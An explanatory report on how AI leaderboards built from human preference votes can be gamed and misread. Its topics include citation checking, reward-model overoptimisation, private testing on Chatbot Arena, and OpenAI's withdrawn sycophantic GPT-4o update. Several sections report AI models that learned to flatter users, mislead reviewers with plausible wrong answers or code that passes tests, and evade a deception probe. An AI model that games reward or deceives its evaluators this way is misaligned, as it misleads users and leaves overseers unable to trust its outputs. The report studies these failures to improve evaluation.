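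Later work supports parts of the result but doesn't replicate it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after training on feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In the Marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that are literally true but misleading. These are measures of satisfaction and language, so they don't show how often anyone accepted a false claim. Wen and colleagues' comparison with known answers is more direct evidence.

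### Do voters check citations?

Checking a citation usually takes only time, because a reader can open the source and see whether it supports the claim. Two arenas have tested whether voters prefer answers whose cited sources support their claims.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied votes between AI models that search the web. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, their site gathered about 12,600 votes on 13 models. To find out which citations supported their claims, they took about 780 conversations and used AI as follows:

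1. Split each answer into separate claims and match each claim to the page it cites.
2. Download the text of the page.
3. Ask a Gemini model whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it.
4. Count the citations of each type in both answers.
5. Add the differences in these counts to the Bradley-Terry model, as style control does with length.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar analysis of 3,000 votes from SciArena, the arena for scientists, using o4-mini to label the citations. They put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category. The table gives each coefficient, with its value in Elo points in brackets. The conversion assumes that one unit is one standard deviation.

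| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of citations | 0.209 (36) | 0.039 (7) |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 (50) | 0.155 (27) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 (47) | Combined with contradicting |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Combined with irrelevant |
| Irrelevant or contradicting citations | Not combined | −0.154 (−27) |

Search Arena's voters favored answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones. Some of the irrelevant citations were only loosely related to the claim, while others came close to supporting it. SciArena's voters favored answers with supporting citations, and answers with more irrelevant or contradicting citations did worse.

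Voters on Search Arena may have used citations as a substitute for checking. The number of citations had no significant effect on their votes when the request was for guidance, such as help with debugging, and had its largest effect when the request was for analysis. Voters can often try a suggested fix, but they can't easily test an analysis of when AI will match human intelligence. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over three rounds tended to treat many references as a sign of quality, whether or not the sources were credible or relevant. They gave different reasons for their scores even when the scores were unanimous.

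### Why the two arenas differ

Voters' expertise could explain the difference, but so could the material they judged. SciArena's early voters were trained researchers, who are more likely to know what a cited paper says. SciArena also gives both models the same extracts, so both answers cite papers on the topic. On Search Arena, each model finds its own pages. A page labelled "irrelevant" there may not support the sentence that cites it but may still be useful to the visitor, for example as further reading.

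The analyses also differ. Zhao and colleagues combined irrelevant with contradicting citations, so their coefficient of −0.154 could mix two effects: researchers might strongly dislike contradicting citations and not mind irrelevant ones at all. Reporting a separate coefficient for each would settle this.

Length may explain why the coefficients for supporting and unsupporting citations are both positive on Search Arena. Longer answers make more claims and so tend to have more citations of every kind, and voters there favored longer answers. Miroyan and colleagues don't mention controlling for length in their support analysis. But a preference for length should raise both coefficients by similar amounts, so it wouldn't explain why the gap between them was only 0.02 on Search Arena, compared with 0.31 on SciArena.

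The opposite signs are probably not due to chance. The coefficients for unsupporting citations differ by 0.42, and by a rough calculation, the margin of error for each coefficient is at least 0.14 with 780 votes and at least 0.07 with 3,000. But these margins are wide enough that Search Arena's voters may have had a moderate preference for supporting citations that the analysis did not detect.

The results are good evidence that many general visitors don't check whether citations support an answer, and weaker evidence that expertise fixes the problem. To separate the explanations, researchers could take one set of answers and replace some of the supporting links with irrelevant ones, leaving the text unchanged. They could then ask scientists and general visitors to compare each version with the same rival answer. If only the scientists chose the altered version less often than the original,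 expertise would be the likely reason.

### Ideas that nobody has tried

Reviewers cannot verify some claims even with more reading time or knowledge. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well experts judge research ideas before anyone has carried them out.

The ideas came from an earlier study in which experts had rated proposals by human researchers and by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing who or what had written each one. All the proposals were for new ways of prompting language models. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea on a topic they had chosen. Of the 43 ideas, 19 came from humans and 24 from the AI. The researchers each spent about 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another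 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing the source of the ideas.

These are the average scores out of 10:

| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

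The AI's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments, but lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, and their overall score fell the most, by about 2.0 points. Blinding kept reviewers from knowing the source of each idea, but they still couldn't know how the experiments would turn out.

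The AI ideas lost their early lead, but the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better. If you count each of the 181 reviews separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty. But four or five reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence about human and AI ideas in general. When Si and colleagues averaged the reviews of each project and compared the 43 averages, none of the differences was significant.

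The first reviewers often assumed that the method would succeed. One wrote, "This is pretty hard to predict", and then described how good the paper would be if the experiments went well. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method had improved on simpler ones. The results also led them to notice problems that the first group had rarely mentioned, such as high computing costs and missing comparisons with earlier methods.

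Some AI proposals also gained from promising work that was expensive to do. One planned to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, which a reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who ran the project replaced the speakers with an AI judge to save time and money. Six AI ideas and no human ones were changed in this way. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions, so these changes explain only a small part of the drop.

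Worse execution of the AI ideas could also be a cause, since researchers spent an average of 94 hours on them and 113 on the human ones. But the reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and almost the same for faithfulness to the original idea. The final scores are still opinions about only 43 projects in one narrow field, but they are better informed than the first set because the reviewers had seen results.

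An idea's scores before it was carried out were also, in most cases, only weakly correlated with its scores afterward, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. This limits what Ideation Arena can show, because Chen and colleagues had experts compare proposals that nobody had carried out and judge their novelty without looking anything up. Its stable leaderboard shows which systems write proposals that experts like, but it doesn't show whether those proposals work.

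### More time, sources and experts

Giving reviewers the source doesn't help much if they have no time to read it. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, reviewers had the passage but were still wrong about 41% to 43% of the time before the approval training. Extra time should help reviewers check claims they can look up, but the experiment didn't measure how much.

Evaluators can use software to save some of reviewers' limited time. A program can instantly check whether a quotation appears in the source, which would have exposed the invented statistics about open-access journals. It would miss a real quotation taken out of context. To catch that, a reviewer needs the surrounding paragraph, which an interface could show next to the claim.

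The programming reviewers could run the code on tests they chose themselves, but after training they still approved almost half the wrong programs. Tests written by someone who hasn't seen the program, covering unusual inputs as well as simple ones, would be harder to game. The official APPS tests averaged 34 per problem, compared with the two or three that people wrote in the pilot.

Experts need to know the particular subject to judge a claim. When three of SciArena's creators reviewed 150 votes from the wider research community, they couldn't assess 17 because they didn't know the material. Of the other 133, they considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong. The true error rate may be higher than this 9%, because the reviewers could already see the votes and had built the site themselves. The ideation study shows that experts also can't make up for missing results.

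Asking reviewers how sure they are is a weak way to filter out their mistakes. After training, the reading model led them to approve more wrong answers with complete confidence. In programming, the increase was mostly at 75% confidence, perhaps because reviewers knew how easy it is to miss a bug. The payment scheme discouraged people from answering "50%", so these figures don't measure their real confidence exactly. But an evaluator who kept only the confident verdicts would have kept many of the new mistakes.

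### Checking facts separately from preference

A single preference vote combines accuracy with everything else a reviewer likes about an answer. Evaluators can measure accuracy and preference separately by having one group check the claims and another choose the better answer. They can then see when the preferred answer is less accurate.

Miroyan and colleagues' results show how different the two measures can be. They tested ten of their search models on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers:

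| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | Win rate on Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 90.6% | 66.7% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro (high search context) | 91.8% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4o with search (high search context) | 89.4% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 91.2% | 29.3% |

GPT-4o mini was about as accurate as the models at the top of the leaderboard, yet it won less than half as often. The voters may still have judged well, because only about a fifth of their questions were simple factual ones, and a model that looks up a date correctly may still write a poor analysis. But the win rates would mislead someone who used them to measure factual accuracy, because they differed widely between models that scored almost the same on the test.

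The reliability of a separate check depends on the person or model doing it. Hosking and colleagues found that a confident tone can mislead even people who are looking for factual errors. AI checkers can handle thousands of citations, as in both arenas, but they also make mistakes. Evaluators should have people who know the subject check a random sample of the AI's labels, including some that it marked as supported, because checking only the citations it flagged would not reveal the errors it missed.

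### Critiques, debate and lie detectors

Another approach is to use AI to help people judge AI. One model can list the faults in another's answer, write test cases for its code, or break a long task into parts that a person can check. In a debate, two models defend different answers and a person decides between them. Wen and colleagues list all four methods and note that most studies of them haven't tested them on subtle, misleading errors. A method that helps people find ordinary bugs may help much less when a model has learned to write incorrect code that passes their tests.

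A critique is most useful when the reviewer can confirm it. Suppose reviewers approve 48% of wrong programs, as they did after training, and a critic supplies an input that causes a failure in half of the programs they wrongly approve. Reviewers who run the input can see the failure without having to trust the critic, so the false approval rate would fall to 24%.

If the critic also persuades reviewers to approve a fifth of the wrong programs they would otherwise have rejected, which is about 10% of all wrong programs, false approvals rise again to about 34%. A critic that gave more false reassurance or found fewer bugs could make reviewers do worse than they would alone. To detect this, a study needs a group that works without the critic, and it has to count the errors the critic adds as well as those it catches.

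The reading experiment shows the danger of one-sided explanations. Each answer came with an argument in its favor but none for the other option. In a debate, a second model could point out that a quotation was invented or is contradicted by the next sentence of the passage. Wen and colleagues cite Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which suggests that persuasiveness can help a reviewer when both sides have it. Debate helps less if both models share a false belief or the reviewer can't check the disputed facts. It also can't supply the missing results when the question is whether a new research method will work.

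Researchers have also tried to bypass the reviewer's judgment with "probes", small programs meant to detect deception from a model's internal activity. One such method scored 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%, on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. When Wen and colleagues tried an improved version on programs from their own trained model, it did little better than guessing. Their training had rewarded programs that looked right, and it did not require the model to represent them internally as lies.

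### Testing the forecast

When only the outcome can settle a question, evaluators can carry out some of the proposals and see whether the preferred ones do better, but this is expensive. Si and colleagues paid researchers $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, or about $2,700 per idea, and paid reviewers $50 per review. Carrying out and reviewing 43 ideas therefore cost more than $120,000, not counting computing.

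A leaderboard's organizers could check expert judgments of research ideas without testing every proposal. They could have researchers carry out a random sample that includes both winning and losing proposals, then check how often the expert favorite in a pair produced the better result. Testing only the favorites would show whether they worked, but not whether the experts were right to prefer them.

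## What happens when developers optimise for the vote

Reviewers' mistakes do more damage once developers try to win votes. Developers have good reason to try, because a high rank helps sell a model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026), for example, announces a new image model with its rank in the headline.

A score built from votes is a measurable proxy for the quality people care about. The two usually rise together, because knowledge and sound reasoning make a model more useful and also win it votes. But a developer who only needs a higher score can look for easier ways to win votes, such as a friendlier opening or a bold title. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general rule that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something.

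Suppose that the quality of different models varies by 100 Elo points (one standard deviation), the appeal of their style varies by 20, and the two are unrelated. If a model's score is the sum of both, the correlation between score and quality is

100 / √(100² + 20²) = 0.98

Now suppose one developer makes 50 versions of a model that differ only in style, and releases the one that wins the most votes. On average, that version will score about 45 points higher than a typical one, although its quality is the same. Score differences among those 50 versions don't reflect quality, even though the score is an excellent guide to quality across all models.

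Developers can raise a model's score by choosing the version that scores best or by training on votes. The chosen version may score well partly by luck and partly because it suits tastes that voters share, while training mainly teaches a model those tastes. People can also manipulate a ranking by casting dishonest votes, which arenas try to detect and remove.

### Choosing the luckiest version

Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, and the votes measure each version's score with a standard error of 10 points. By luck, some versions will score too high and others too low. The highest of ten such scores lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so a developer who publishes only that one will report a score about 15 points too high. The excess grows slowly with the number of versions:

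| Equally good versions tested | Average excess in the best score, in Elo points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

Scoring the winner only on new votes removes the excess, because the luck that helped it win doesn't affect those votes. Adding new votes to the old ones only reduces the excess. If the winner had 2,000 votes before release and gets 2,000 more, about half of the 15 points remain.

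In practice, versions differ. If their true scores vary by 10 points, as much as the measurement error, the best of ten will score about 22 points above the average version. Half of that lead is luck and will disappear in a retest. The rest is a real advantage in winning votes, but not necessarily in quality. If the version won because it writes longer answers, new voters who also prefer longer answers will favour it again.

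### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues investigated how much of this was happening on Chatbot Arena. They combined data on 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, whose models are ranked on the leaderboard.

Some developers tested unreleased models on the site under code names, and they could see the scores without having to publish them. In battles sampled between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Meta had 16 more on the leaderboard for questions about images. Private testing was common overall. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

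The paper's simulation of the advantage doesn't show how much any developer gained, because the result depends almost entirely on how much the versions' measured scores are assumed to vary. In one passage, picking the best of 10 versions adds about 100 points, which requires the scores to vary by about 65 points. In another, picking the best of 20 adds about 50 points, which requires them to vary by about 27.

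Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the real site, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap. This supports their argument, because a developer who can hide one result can keep the higher one. With scores this imprecise, picking the higher-scoring of two identical copies gains about 6 points on average.

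They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Two versions equally good at winning votes would differ by this much only about 3% of the time, so the higher-scoring one was probably better at winning them.

### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Each battle also shows a developer what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%, and that proprietary models together had received 61.4%. Private versions increase a developer's share because each one adds more battles. In Cohere's own test, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% with one version on the site to 19.4% with three.

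LMArena objected that the researchers had put the share of open models at 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models whose developers release only the weights. These add up to 38.6%, so the two sides now roughly agree on the numbers.

The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on older prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task, with prompts gradually shifting from one kind to the other. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking of all four. The simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but because it used invented models with large differences between tasks, it doesn't establish that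 this happened on Arena.

### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this confused users, who didn't find the model better than others ranked below it. The likely explanation was that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that was different from the one users could get.

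In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, LMArena responded that Meta's interpretation of the rules did not match what LMArena expected, and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model for human preference. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the battle results for public review and added the downloadable version of Maverick to the arena.

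Retesting the experimental version on new votes would not have solved this problem. Its score may have fairly measured how much visitors liked it, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different model. The episode also doesn't show how much Meta gained from testing 27 private versions, because the customization alone could have won many votes.

### LMArena's reply and the later rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the 100-point estimate, saying the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also says that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

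The 11 points are a plausible estimate of the effect of luck alone. If 64% of votes name a winner and the rest count as half-wins, a model with 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 5 points, and the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 11 points too high. The estimate leaves out real differences between versions. LMArena considers finding those differences a benefit of private testing, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the votes measure what users need, but if the versions differ mainly in how well they flatter, private testing helps a developer pick the one that flatters users most.

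Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy, adopts some of them:

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private test | Arena shares the results privately with the developer |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, and Arena's capacity sets the limit |
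| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

As the main safeguard against lucky scores, LMArena (2025) labels a model's score "preliminary" if developers first tested the model anonymously, and keeps the label until the model collects enough fresh votes. This policy, published in September 2025, goes further than LMArena's original plan to label scores only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel.

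The label warns readers, but the policy doesn't require Arena to discard votes from before release. If those votes still count, the score still reflects part of the luck. Arena can exclude old votes, and says it did so in July 2026, when it updated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to count only votes from 1 July onwards.

A newer rule deals with the mismatch in the Llama 4 case. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer who launches a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that it is identical to the planned public release. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can be retested.

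### Training on votes

Choosing among versions can only find the best of what a developer has already made, while training on votes can produce something that voters like more. To estimate the effect, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model in the same way, except for the share of training examples that came from Chatbot Arena. They tested the results on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, where GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

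| Share of training data from the arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the "112%" gain reported in the paper's abstract. LMArena objects that an AI judge and a fixed set of questions can't show what would happen on the live arena. This is a fair objection to the size of the estimate, though it doesn't make the effect unlikely.

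The experiment is weaker evidence that arena data made the model better only at pleasing voters. MMLU scores barely changed, but a chatbot can get better at explaining and following instructions without learning more facts. To tell useful learning from overfitting, the researchers would have needed an independent test of the kind of help arena visitors ask for.

Arena has since shown that training on votes can raise a model's rank on a live leaderboard. In *How to Post-Train Text-to-Image Models* (October 2026), Arena reports that it trained the image model FLUX.2-dev with 5 million votes and a set of explicit criteria. The model rose to second place for image generation, though the criteria may account for some of the gain. People who ask for pictures may also mostly want ones they find pleasing, so a similar gain for medical advice would be more worrying.

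### When the learned score and real quality separate

During training, developers use a reward model to predict reviewers' preferences instead of asking reviewers to judge each answer. The reward model will overrate some answers, and the harder developers optimise for high scores, the more of these overrated answers they get. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

The classic study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then looked for answers that the smaller models scored highly. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the "true" score rose at first, then leveled off and fell.

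One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest learned score. The gain in true quality followed the curve

gain = d × (α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it. In an invented example where α is 1 and β is 0.25, picking the best of 10 answers gains 0.83, and picking the best of 150 gains 1.00, which is the peak. Picking the best of a million gains only 0.38, although the reward model scores that answer highest.

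Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem in these experiments. But a model stood in for people, and its preferences counted as correct by definition. The decline therefore came from the smaller reward models' failure to copy those preferences. A reward model that copied real voters perfectly would still reproduce their shared mistakes, such as approving incorrect programs, as reviewers did in Wen and colleagues' study.

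### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

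Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called that the wrong decision.

A larger trial would probably not have revealed the problem if most users enjoyed the flattery. The ratings also differed from blind votes between two answers because ChatGPT users rated single answers to their own messages, which were often about their plans and feelings.

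The case is less conclusive about the value of experts. The testers sensed a change in tone but did not clearly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI wrote its account after the failure was public. Testers may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Still, OpenAI concluded that concerns about a model's behavior should block a release even when the numbers look good.

### Votes and factual accuracy in 2026

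Newer evidence comes from a factuality ranking that Arena introduced in July 2026. For a random sample of battles, an AI system splits each answer into claims and searches the web to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The answer with the higher average likelihood wins the factual comparison. Arena has checked more than 2 million claims this way and found that 87% of those in its Text Arena were true.

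Preference scores have risen over time at nearly every developer. Arena reports that only OpenAI's models have also become steadily more factual, although xAI's recent Grok releases have improved. Google's and Anthropic's models have remained about as factual over the past year, and the older Gemini 2.5 models are still Google's most factual. Harder questions are unlikely to explain the lack of improvement, because both models in a comparison answer the same prompt.

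The result is consistent with overoptimization, in which a score rises while an independent measure levels off, but doesn't prove that it happened. Models may have won more votes by becoming clearer or more helpful. They may also have started making more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong. Arena found a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality, so voters don't seem to favor falsehoods, but their votes give developers little reason to remove them.

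Arena lets readers switch on a combined ranking in which factual accuracy counts for 25%. If developers optimize for this ranking, their models will have to score well with both voters and the AI checker. This should discourage confident mistakes. It could also lead to answers with fewer checkable claims, because the checker never penalizes an answer for making none. Arena expects voters to vote against answers that are unhelpful as a result.

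### Arena's customers

Arena now earns money from companies that it ranks. Model developers and other companies pay it for detailed analyses of how their models perform with Arena's visitors. According to Constantin, Arena introduced this service in September 2025, and it had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. Arena's chief executive acknowledges that the income depends on how much customers use the service, so Arena needs them to keep using it.

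This creates a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that Arena changes scores for customers. Arena has published its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation but not the unreleased votes. Arena also has a financial reason to keep offering private tests, which developers value partly because they can keep bad results to themselves.

Private tests also help developers learn what voters like. Arena gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve those models. This can lead to better answers for everyone, but it also makes the leaderboard a less independent test of the resulting models.

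### What AutoEval's 0.98 correlation shows

On 30 July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, Arena launched AutoEval, which scores a new model before people have voted on it. Arena trained a reward model on millions of past votes and uses it as follows:

1. Take a real prompt from the arena, together with an answer that another model gave.
2. Have the new model answer the same prompt.
3. Let the reward model score both answers and turn the difference into a probability that a voter would prefer the new one.
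4. Combine these predicted votes with human votes on the other models, and calculate the ranking in the usual way.

This takes less than an hour. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

To test the method, Arena trained the reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scored models released afterwards. AutoEval's ranking correlated with the later human ranking at above 0.98, which is good evidence that past votes can predict how the public will rank new models.

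But such a high correlation is weak evidence that AutoEval orders closely matched models correctly. Suppose it ranked 40 models and swapped every pair of neighbors, putting the second model first, the fourth third, and so on. The Spearman correlation, the usual measure for rankings, would still be 0.996. LMSYS (2024) itself warned that Spearman correlation may be unreliable for comparing rankings because it ignores their uncertainty.

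Arena reports that in tests on more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the model that voters preferred over 90% of the time when two models were more than 10 points apart. This is impressive because a 10-point lead means winning only 51.4% of votes. But if voters reward long answers or miss false claims, a reward model that predicts their votes well will do the same.

The correlation also comes from models that developers had finished before AutoEval was public. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist promising models from a large pool, and the correlation may not hold under those conditions. If AutoEval misjudges each version's score by about 5 points, a developer who uses it to choose among 200 equally good versions will pick one that looks about 14 points better than it is. Human votes would later correct that error, but not any mistake that AutoEval had learned from the voters.

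Arena could measure how much AutoEval overrates such winners by publishing the human scores of versions that developers chose for their high AutoEval scores. If the human scores were regularly lower than AutoEval predicted, the 0.98 would not apply to models tuned for AutoEval.

### Whether fresh prompts make the vote harder to game

Arena defends its approach mainly by arguing that real people keep asking new questions. A developer can train on the answers to a fixed test, by accident or on purpose, and the model will then score well without having learned the skill. Nobody can memorize answers to questions that visitors haven't asked yet. Visitors also ask about things they want to know, which test writers may not have thought of.

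Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or about 9% counting close matches. If 9% of a month's prompts were repeats, a model that won every one of them and half of the rest would win 54.5% of its votes and gain about 31 rating points. Memorizing repeated prompts probably gains much less, because many of them have no single best answer and no real model would win them all.

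Voters' tastes change less than their questions do. Their preference for longer answers was almost the same in April 2025 as in August 2024. AutoEval depends on this stability, since it can predict votes on new answers only if people keep liking the same kinds of answer. Developers can also use these stable tastes to train their models. New prompts protect Arena from memorized answers, but a developer who has learned that voters like long, confident answers can still use that knowledge when the prompts change.
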